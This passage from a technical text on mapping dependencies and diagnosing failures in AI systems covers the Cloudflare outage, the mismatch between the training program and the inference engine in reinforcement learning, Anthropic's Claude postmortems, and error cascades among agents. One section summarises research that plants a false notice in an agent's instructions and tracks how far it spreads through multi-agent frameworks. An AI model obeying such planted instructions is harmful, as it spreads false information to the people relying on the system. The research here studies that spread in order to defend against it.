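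Five pairs are still unresolved, including whether the encoder also relies on the checker. It probably does, because they share a processor, and in that case all 30 pairs are connected. The calculation does not estimate how probable any of these failures is.

A matrix of the six parts also cannot show the faulty driver that stopped the encoder and the checker together. Shared servers, suppliers and databases need their own rows and columns, even if no product team owns them. Adding the servers as a seventh part raises the number of pairs to 42.

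### Comparing the sources of evidence

The obvious way to find dependencies is to ask the people who own each part, but their memory is unreliable. Johan had forgotten the napkin, so an interview with him would have missed it. Engineers commonly use four other methods, and each misses different dependencies.

| Evidence | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Ask each team what it relies on | Anything people forgot or never noticed |
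| Request tracing | Label a request and log every part that handles it | Anything settled before the request arrived, such as which encoder built the index |
| Data lineage | Record which program, in which version, produced each file | Dependencies through timing, capacity or permissions |
| Files that change together | Search the version history for files that engineers keep editing at the same time | Dependencies that have not yet forced a change, and parts whose code belongs to a supplier |
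| Fault injection | Slow, stop or corrupt one part on purpose and watch the others | Faults that nobody thought to inject |

Data lineage would be the easiest way to find the mismatch between the encoder and the index. Request tracing would show a question passing through the encoder and the retriever normally and on time. Stopping the encoder would show only that the assistant needs one. To expose the version problem by injecting a fault, an engineer would have to substitute an encoder of the wrong version, and so would already have to suspect a mismatch.

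Fault injection is much better for finding the checker's two-second limit. Slowing the checker by three seconds would show unchecked replies going out, regardless of what the teams remembered about the design.

Version history can also suggest a dependency that doesn't exist, since two files may change together only because somebody reformatted both. It is therefore sensible to treat interviews and records as sources of suspected dependencies and to test the ones that matter most. The best evidence that a dependency exists is a test that reveals it on the running system, but a test that shows nothing is only weak evidence against it.

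### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages for about three hours because engineers had changed the permissions on one of Cloudflare's databases. Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day, including the database query involved and a timeline.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the model's features, which are the traits of a request that the model uses to compute this score. Because bots change their tactics quickly, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to all its machines.

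The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. Two databases held tables of that name, but the account that ran the query could read the column listing of only one. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to make the second listing visible to such accounts, as part of a project to control access more finely. The query then returned the columns from both databases, and the feature file filled with duplicates.

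Cloudflare's bot detector reserved memory for at most 200 features. It was using about 60, so the limit must have looked generous, and the process that produced the feature file did not enforce it. When a file with more than 200 entries arrived, the detector could not handle the error and crashed, and requests that depended on it failed. Cloudflare writes that the rows "more than" doubled, which doesn't quite fit its other numbers, because going from about 60 to over 200 would mean more than tripling.

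The outage involved two of the nine kinds of dependency. The query depended on permissions, because it returned the right result only while its account could not see the second database. The detector depended on capacity, because it was designed on the assumption that the file would stay short. If the detector had rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one, the duplicates would probably not have caused an outage. Cloudflare ended the main part of the outage in much the same way, by distributing an older file.

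Customers on Cloudflare's older proxy software, which also runs the detector, saw no error pages. But the detector gave every request a score of zero, so customers' rules for blocking bots turned away real visitors. Engineers call it silent degradation when output gets worse while every component still reports that it is healthy.

The failure revealed more dependencies as it spread. A storage service relied on the proxy, and its errors fell once engineers let it bypass the proxy at about 13:05. Customers could not log in to their control panels because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had stopped loading. Debugging software that added details to each error used so much processor time that it slowed Cloudflare's responses.

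Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering. They were updating the database machine by machine, so the job that generated the file every five minutes produced a good or a bad one depending on which machine it ran on. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. A correct file reached the network at 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

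The question about capacity would probably have uncovered the limit of 200, because that number is written in the detector's code. The permission would have been harder to find, because the people who wrote the query would have had to think of a second listing that had never appeared under their account.

### Same weights, different probabilities

Two programs can also compute different results from the same model. AI companies improve language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of good answers more likely. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs the model to generate answers quickly, and a separate program, the trainer, adjusts the model's weights. A diagram would show weights going to the engine and answers going back to the trainer. But the training method also assumes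 that both programs assign the same probability to every token, and in practice the probabilities differ.

The disagreement between the engine and the trainer starts with rounding. Most companies train in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which has no number between 256 and 258. Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds to BF16 after each step. Adding from the left gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 both times. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Without rounding, both orders would give 258. The engine and the trainer add in different orders because their developers optimised them for different jobs.

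The order of additions can change even within one engine. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list the number and model of the processors sharing the work among the causes. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), mainly blames the changing load on the server. When more requests arrive at once, the batch is larger and the software splits its sums differently.

Mixture-of-experts models make the disagreement between the inference engine and the trainer worse. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, which changes the rest of the calculation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran answers to 2,048 mathematics problems through an engine and a trainer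 with the same weights. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounding explains the many small disagreements, while differing choices of expert greatly enlarge the rare extreme ones.

The trainer then learns from a biased sample. Write π for the trainer's probabilities, μ for the engine's, and R(y) for the score of an answer y. Basic reinforcement learning needs this average:

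E[R(y) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π

Here ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that would make y more likely. But the engine supplies the answers, so the trainer computes the same average with y drawn from μ instead of π. The error can build up over a long answer. If π were 0.1% higher than μ on every token, their probabilities for an 8,000-token answer would differ by a factor of almost 3,000. This is an extreme case, because real errors partly cancel.

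*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives clear evidence that a mismatch between the trainer's probabilities and the inference engine's does harm. The researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM. With vLLM, a mixture-of-experts model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and its score on math competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

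In another experiment, with a smaller model, a standard measure of how much each update changed the model stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so someone watching only that measure would have missed the problem.

### Choosing a fix for the mismatch

Changing the number format may be the simplest repair. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched both the training and inference programs from BF16 to FP16, an older 16-bit format with three more bits for precision and three fewer for range. This made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. They also trained a model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%. In BF16, a common training method peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another before it collapsed,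 while training in FP16 reached 99%. They note that very large models might exceed FP16's range.

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues recorded which experts the engine had picked and made the trainer use the same ones. Without this replay, one training run crashed at step 60. By then, the engine and the trainer gave probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two for about 10% of tokens. With replay, none of the main runs crashed in 180 steps, and training was 3.45% slower. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this from an earlier kind of replay, which repeats the trainer's own choices. The earlier kind keeps the experts fixed while the weights change, but it doesn't remove the mismatch with the engine.

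Other researchers leave the disagreement alone and correct for it by multiplying each token's contribution by π/μ. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the engine gave it 0.5, the weight is 1.2. A few tokens get enormous weights, so engineers cap them. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that a fixed cap mostly affects tokens of which the model is unsure, and they propose a cap that depends on the trainer's probability p:

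weight = min(π/μ, 1 + λ(1 − p))

With λ set to 1 for illustration, the cap is 1.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the best average over five mathematics tests among the methods compared.

Qi and colleagues object that such corrections can add about 25% to the cost of training and still leave a mismatch when the model is deployed. Training tunes the weights for the trainer's arithmetic, but customers use the model through an inference engine, whose arithmetic differs.

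The right correction also depends on the cause. To save time, many companies let the engine go on writing answers with old weights while the trainer moves ahead, which adds a version mismatch to the numerical one. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by having the trainer also evaluate each token with the engine's old weights:

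log π_new − log μ = (log π_new − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ)

The first bracket is the effect of the old weights, and the second is the effect of different arithmetic. Li and colleagues trained a small model on number puzzles under each condition. One correction, called score centering, removes the part of an update that doesn't depend on which possible token does better. When the engine used very low precision, the model trained with this correction reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as training without a mismatch. When the engine used old weights, the model reached only 12.2% with score centering alone and 32.0% with score centering and reweighting combined. The runs lasted only 40 steps. Even so, a map entry should state the kind of dependency, because "the trainer relies on the engine" would not be enough to choose a fix.

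Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem numerical error causes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is a failure of optimisation that develops during training, and reports that adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer keeps training stable. Ma and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before their runs crashed, which fits this view. Li and colleagues found that the numerical part stayed roughly constant, but they deliberately studied runs that had not collapsed. The VeXact experiments show that a difference in arithmetic alone can make a run fail at a given learning rate, but they don't rule out that the run would have succeeded at another.

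### How a dependency map goes wrong

At best, each entry in the matrix was true on the day somebody checked it. If Cloudflare's engineers had mapped the feature file that morning, they could have tested the query, counted about 60 features and found nothing to record. Hours later the same query returned duplicates, although nobody had edited it. Each entry needs a date and a version beside it. When a team changes a part's version, permissions, server or supplier, it should reset every entry in that part's row and column to a question mark. For one of the shop's parts, that means rechecking ten pairs.

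An entry of 0 deserves the least trust, because it means only that someone went through the questions and thought of no dependency. The nine questions are also incomplete, and Li and colleagues describe a mismatch that none of them clearly covers. An engine may send its answers to the trainer as text, which the trainer splits into tokens again. The same text can be split in more than one way, so the trainer may adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. This can happen even when both programs have the same weights and precision and the text arrives intact. Sending the token IDs along with the answer prevents it. A team that discovers a dependency like this should add a tenth question and ask it about all 30 pairs.

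## Diagnosing a fault that involves several layers

Complaints often reveal a dependency that nobody has mapped. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed postmortems explaining what went wrong in two such cases, and why. Each time, users said for weeks that Claude had become worse, and Anthropic eventually found three separate causes. Both are the company's own accounts. Outsiders can't inspect the servers involved in the first case, but one customer's records allow a partial check of the second.

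### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September of that year. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as its own. A single model name therefore refers to many combinations of hardware and software.

The first fault was in request routing. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming feature that would let Claude Sonnet 4 read a million tokens at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

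A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. The errors came in runs because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the message before. Some users therefore got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

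The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault began a day after the second and was in the code that selects each token. It came from the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. In Lin and Zhang's eleven-layer stack, the routing fault would belong to layer 8 and the compiler fault to layer 4. But users experienced both as the model getting worse, which would be a fault at layer 5.

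### How a workaround hid the compiler fault

To choose the next token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and picks at random among those. The model is too large for one chip, so it runs on several, which have to compare their candidates with each other.

Claude computed token probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format. The TPU hardware for this work is built for 32-bit numbers, and by default the compiler could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree. In a simplified illustration, one step computes the highest probability as 0.4130 in 32 bits, while another step rounds it to 0.4121 in 16 bits. A filter that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4130 would then discard the most probable token.

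In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero, a setting at which Claude should always choose that token. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to mixed precision, and on 26 August they released a rewrite that fixed it. They removed the workaround in the same release because they believed it was no longer needed.

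But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable of these tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results. This is an example of masking, in which one fault, workaround or setting hides another fault.

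The newly exposed fault was hard to reproduce. Its behavior depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It later replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, after finding that doing so no longer slowed the system much.

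### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases it to a small group first. Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a program that Claude fixes on the second attempt counts as a success, even though the user had to wait.

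The evaluations were also noisy. If an evaluation had gone through the faulty routing in early August, about eight of every 1,000 questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all eight, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 points. An evaluation that ran on correctly configured servers could not have found the routing error. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

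Complaints could have helped engineers diagnose the faults, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. So engineers often could not see the failing exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) is about Claude Code rather than the models it runs. Claude Code is a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, runs its tools and manages the record of the conversation.

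In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort, which influences how long Claude thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users complained, but most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company reversed the change on 7 April. In this case, Anthropic knew about the loss from its tests but misjudged how much it would matter to users.

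The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming an idle session less expensive. Claude Code normally sends the conversation so far, including Claude's earlier reasoning, with every request. Anthropic's servers keep recently processed text in a cache, so resending it costs little. After a long pause the text is no longer in the cache, so the next request is expensive. Engineers therefore made Claude Code clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour.

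A bug made Claude Code keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. Claude continued to work but increasingly lacked any record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

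The bug involved the interaction of three subsystems: Claude Code's management of the conversation, the Claude API, and Claude's extended reasoning. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch it. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

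Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the necessary code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a reviewer has to see the code on both sides of a boundary, though the test covered only one bug and the investigators already knew where to look. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

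The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. Anthropic then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line on 20 April. It said the line had done harm together with other prompt changes, so a test of the line alone might have missed some of the effect.

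### A customer's audit of the 2026 case

Independent commentators broadly accepted Anthropic's postmortem. Willison (2026) concluded that real problems in the harness, not the models, had caused the complaints. But the most detailed outside evidence fits the postmortem poorly.

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She published her results in early April, before the postmortem appeared. A summary on ai-suka.pages.dev (2026) gives her figures for how often Claude edited a file without reading it first. The table compares these figures with the dates of Anthropic's changes.

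| Period | Edits without reading the file first | Changes in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.2% | Adaptive thinking, from 9 February |
| 13 February to 7 March | 24.2% | Adaptive thinking, and medium effort from early March |
| 8 to 23 March | 33.7% | Adaptive thinking and medium effort |

The caching bug and the prompt line can't explain any of these figures, because both came later. Medium effort can explain at most the third period and the last few days of the second. These dates don't support the judgment in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* that Laurenzo's symptoms align closely with the three causes.

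Her estimates of how much Claude was thinking support the same conclusion. The median fell from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to about 720 in late February, before any change named in the postmortem. The text of the reasoning was not always available, so she estimated its length from the length of a coded signature stored beside it. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 cases where she could compare them.

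The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that it had become the default with the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February. He later read five conversations a user had submitted. In the logs, every request was set to high effort, which ruled out the lowered default as the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and Cherny suspected adaptive thinking. The user turned it off at his suggestion but reported similar failures.

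Laurenzo's audit is also limited because it covers one customer's work, and that work changed. Her percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and more than 14,000 in each of the others, so she may have been giving Claude different tasks. A new model also came out on the same day as adaptive thinking, and her records alone can't separate their effects. The audit is good evidence that the three named causes don't explain everything she saw, but weaker evidence for any particular fourth cause.

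*The Claude Code Nerf*, an essay from early April 2026, offered an economic explanation. It reports that Laurenzo's usage in March would have cost $42,121 at standard prices, while she paid $400 for her subscription. It argues that a company in this position will quietly reduce how much its product thinks. The figures show a motive, but they don't show that Anthropic acted on it. Anthropic denies ever intentionally degrading its models, and says it lowered the default effort to shorten waits and told users in a dialog.

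### Matching complaints to every layer's changes

A diagnosis can start with a timeline that lists complaints alongside every change in every layer, including changes that seem too routine to matter. Anthropic saw negative reports jump on 29 August 2025 but did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The load-balancing team would have had no reason to expect the change to affect the quality of answers.

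Each complaint should include the model, platform, software version and time. For instance, stray Thai characters appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on Amazon's or Google's, which narrowed the search to the differences between them. For the caching bug, the most useful detail would have been how long the session had been idle, which a user would be unlikely to mention.

The change closest to a jump in complaints may only have made an older fault worse. Reversing the load-balancing change would have reduced the misrouting without ending it, because the routing error had begun 24 days before it. Dates are also less useful when changes are frequent. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five coding harnesses. At ten a week, almost any complaint will come less than a day after a release. Complaints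 are also noisy, and in both cases Anthropic found the early ones hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Customers usually have only part of the timeline. A provider may announce a new model but not a new compiler setting, so a customer should at least record the harness version and the settings of each session.

### Changing one layer at a time

Once a timeline has identified the changes that may have caused a fault, an engineer can test them by replaying the same cases with every layer fixed except one. In the shop example, the engineer could replay the question about returning shoes, restoring the previous version of one recently changed part at a time. Restoring the old encoder would bring back the passage with the 30-day limit, while restoring an old version of the output checker would change nothing. This test is meant to find the change that caused the fault, whereas the earlier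 method of repairing one component at a time measures how much a better component would improve the results.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness from the Chinese company Alibaba, with one unchanged model on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 bug-fixing tasks twice. Token use rose by 139% in one release and by 182% in another, though both had passed the project's automated checks. A user who saw only the higher bills might well have blamed the model. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly across the series.

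The experiment took 3,500 runs and several weeks to test one harness with one model, and smaller effects still remained uncertain. The share of solved tasks fell from 39.4% to 32.5% after a release that included a change to the code that translates the model's tool requests. But two runs of the same release gave different results on about 12% of tasks, so chance could account for much of that drop.

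Existing records can sometimes rule out a layer with very little work, as when Cherny checked the effort setting in the logs. Customers can also check whether the model behind a provider's interface has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (December 2025) describes a method that compares the token probabilities the interface returns over time, and reports that the method detects changes as small as a single step of further training. The method works only where the provider returns those probabilities, and it can't show whether the answers have become worse.

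Holding everything else fixed is difficult. In a separate post on infrastructure noise, Anthropic points out that two agents with different computing resources and time limits are not taking the same test, so the test machines are another layer to control. Observing the system can also alter it, as when the top-k fault changed after engineers switched on debugging tools. When two layers fail only in combination, restoring either one makes the problem disappear, which can lead the team responsible for each layer to blame the other.

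A replay also needs the original conversation. Cherny could read the five conversations because a user had sent them through the bug-report command. Users who send reports are not a random sample, and companies with confidential code may never send one. Reading everyone's conversations would give engineers better evidence, but many customers would refuse to give up that privacy. Claude Code keeps session records on the user's own computer, which allowed Laurenzo to do the audit without giving Anthropic any more access.

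### Looking for masking before removing a workaround

Engineers usually remove a workaround once they have fixed the problem it was meant for. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers had good reason to do so, because they had correctly traced the missing token to its cause and could reproduce the fault with a short piece of code. However, they did not know what else the workaround was doing.

Releasing the repair first and removing the workaround in a later release is safer. Anthropic made both changes at once, so when approximate top-k gave wrong results, engineers could have suspected either the new arithmetic or the missing workaround. If the workaround had been removed later, the wrong results would have started only then, and engineers could have traced them to the removal. Before removing the workaround, engineers can also compare outputs with and without it, over many batch sizes and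 settings rather than only the case in the original bug report.

Such a comparison might still have missed the top-k fault, which appeared only in certain configurations. Two releases also take longer than one. Keeping every workaround indefinitely isn't a good idea either, since later code can come to rely on it, much as in the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues describe. Removing this workaround harmed users, but it also exposed a fault that Anthropic could then repair.

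Masking can also make a product seem to work better in testing than it does for users. Experiments running at Anthropic hid the caching bug from the people trying to reproduce it. The company has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Those staff won't be trying out new features, so the company also needs people using versions that include them.

### Suspecting several causes when symptoms conflict

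In both cases the complaints seemed to contradict each other. In 2025, some users saw foreign characters, others saw generally weaker answers, and many saw nothing unusual. In 2026, the three changes affected different users on different dates. An engineer looking for a single explanation may reject a correct but partial explanation because it doesn't fit the remaining complaints.

Engineers can better diagnose these faults by sorting complaints by model, platform and date, looking for a cause for each group, and checking which complaints stop after each repair. If Anthropic had stopped investigating after it restored high effort on 7 April, it would have missed the caching bug, which was still active. That bug was probably also active when the user turned off adaptive thinking and saw no improvement. It could have kept his sessions bad even if adaptive thinking was also at fault, so his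 result doesn't rule out adaptive thinking as a cause.

However, a single cause can produce symptoms that seem unrelated. The caching bug made Claude forgetful and used up customers' limits. At Cloudflare, one faulty query produced an outage that looked like an attack. Looking for several causes also divides investigators' time and gives them no clear point to stop.

When a suspect change is easy to reverse, a team can reverse it without waiting for proof. Anthropic thought the top-k fault might have affected Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the fault there after an extensive investigation, but it reversed the change anyway. That protected users with little downside, though Anthropic still doesn't know whether the fault ever affected Sonnet 4.

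## Estimating how far a failure will spread, and containing it

The effects of a fault can keep spreading while engineers look for its cause. The dependency matrix shows which parts a fault could reach, but not how likely it is to reach them or how much damage it would do. Short calculations can give rough estimates of both. Which calculation to use depends on whether an error travels along a chain of steps, agents copy it to each other through a network, or other parts have to take over the work of a failed one.

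### Errors in a chain of steps

Suppose an agent completes a task in ten steps, gets each step right 98% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Almost one task in five fails, although each step looks reliable. Now suppose a check after each step catches and repairs 70% of the errors. Only 0.6% of steps then leave an error behind, and the chance of success rises:

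0.994¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

With n steps, an error probability of p per step, and a share d of errors caught, the chance of success is (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

A single check at the end that caught 70% of spoiled results would do about as well, at 94.5%. But it would have to detect errors that up to nine later steps had built on, and the agent would have to redo the whole task instead of one step.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. If each check also rejects 5% of correct steps, about 40% of flawless ten-step runs will set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent repeat a step, but not if it calls a person.

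The errors may not be independent either. Errors that fall on the same tasks spoil fewer results than independent errors would, as with components run in sequence. But a check that shares the agent's blind spots would catch fewer errors than its test results suggest.

Engineers who lack exact figures can use a simpler limit. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that when n agents each do part of a job and any surviving error spoils the result, the job fails at most n times as often as a single agent. The proof assumes independent errors, but the limit holds without that assumption, because the chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the steps' error rates. For the ten steps, the sum is 20%, close to the exact 18%.

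Some tasks offer little to check the output against. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) points out that in long-horizon planning nothing shows whether a plan was the best one, so early errors compound over the later steps.

### Errors that agents pass to each other

An error can multiply when each part sends its output to several others. Suppose the shop adds a group of agents that each send their notes to three others. If an agent relies on a false note half the time, one error produces 1.5 new ones on average, and those produce 2.25 more. After five rounds, the expected total is about 21 errors, including the first.

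With k consumers per agent and a probability a that a consumer accepts the error, the number of new errors changes by a factor of k × a each round. Errors grow if k × a is above 1. Below 1 they die out, and the expected total, including the original error, is:

1 / (1 − ka)

With three consumers, an acceptance probability of 0.3 gives a total of 10, while 0.2 gives only 2.5. Near the threshold, a slightly better check or one fewer consumer can prevent most of the damage. The formula overstates the spread in a small group because errors soon reach agents that already have them.

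An engineer can estimate *a* by planting errors and measuring the fraction that the next agent relies on. Even if the next agent relies on none of 100 planted errors, *a* could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a failure could still grow as it spreads through a system where each agent has more than 33 consumers.

Agents can also drop an error after accepting it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, include this in a model of language-model agents that work in rounds. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the error in round t:

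sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

β is the probability of accepting the error from one sender, and δ is the probability of dropping it between rounds. The product runs over the agents whose output agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that keeps the error, and the second covers one that newly accepts it from at least one sender.

While the error is still rare, it grows if βρ > δ. The network's spectral radius ρ measures how fast messages multiply as agents keep passing them on. If every agent sends to k others, ρ equals k. If agents also drop every error after one round, δ is 1 and the condition becomes ka > 1.

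Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs in four arrangements of agents and found values of δ between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error. When recovery is this weak, an error can grow even at a low acceptance probability wherever the agents exchange messages in loops.

The condition isn't a complete test of safety. A chain with no loops never meets it, because its spectral radius is zero, but an error can still travel to the end of the chain. The researchers call their indicator a heuristic and don't claim that it predicts risk accurately.

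### Experiments with planted and ordinary errors

To measure the spread, Xie and colleagues used six popular frameworks for building groups of agents and planted an outdated but plausible notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some groups that included a reviewer or tester.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent directs the others. An error planted in the central agent reached every agent in both frameworks, while an error planted in a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A team that can run only a few checks should therefore start with the agents whose output most other agents read.

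These figures are closer to a worst case than to an average. Developers train models to follow standing instructions, so a notice placed there is more like a wrong configuration than a passing mistake. When the researchers put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final output. The main exception was MetaGPT, where it spoiled 46.7% of results on one set of logic and calculation problems.

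Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that models make on their own. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. They split the answers into individual claims and scored, from 0 to 1, how far these lacked factual support.

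In the three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so errors shrank. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were correct or less wrong afterwards, and only 7.3% got worse. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents deleted some claims and introduced errors into a few correct ones.

Part of the improvement comes from the order of the models. The average scores by position match the average scores by model to six decimal places, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in these runs and Llama 3, which had the lowest score, always went last in the three-agent chains. In a separate test that varied the order, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.418 when it went first, so reading other models' answers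 also seems to have helped it.

The two studies probably disagree because later agents could check the information in one but not in the other. A model was trained on many descriptions of photosynthesis, so it can correct a wrong one, but it has no way to check whether a company has moved its data. A wrong return period in the shop is much more like the notice about the data source.

### Comparing arrangements of agents

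*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, using the same tools and prompts and matching the computing budgets. Its measure of error amplification varied widely.

| Arrangement | How it works | Error amplification in run logs | Overhead compared with one agent |
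|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 0% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs and checks the others | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus messages between workers | 5.1 | 515% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 7.8 | 263% |
| Independent | A program joins the separate outputs together | 17.2 | 58% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures created. It does not mean that seventeen times as many tasks failed, which would be impossible because single agents already failed 53% of tasks on average. When Kim and colleagues compared the shares of failed tasks directly, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The estimate of extra work did not significantly predict success after they controlled for efficiency and other features of coordination. *Biological Motifs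 for Agentic Control* also warns against treating 17.2 and 4.4 as direct examples of its theorem.

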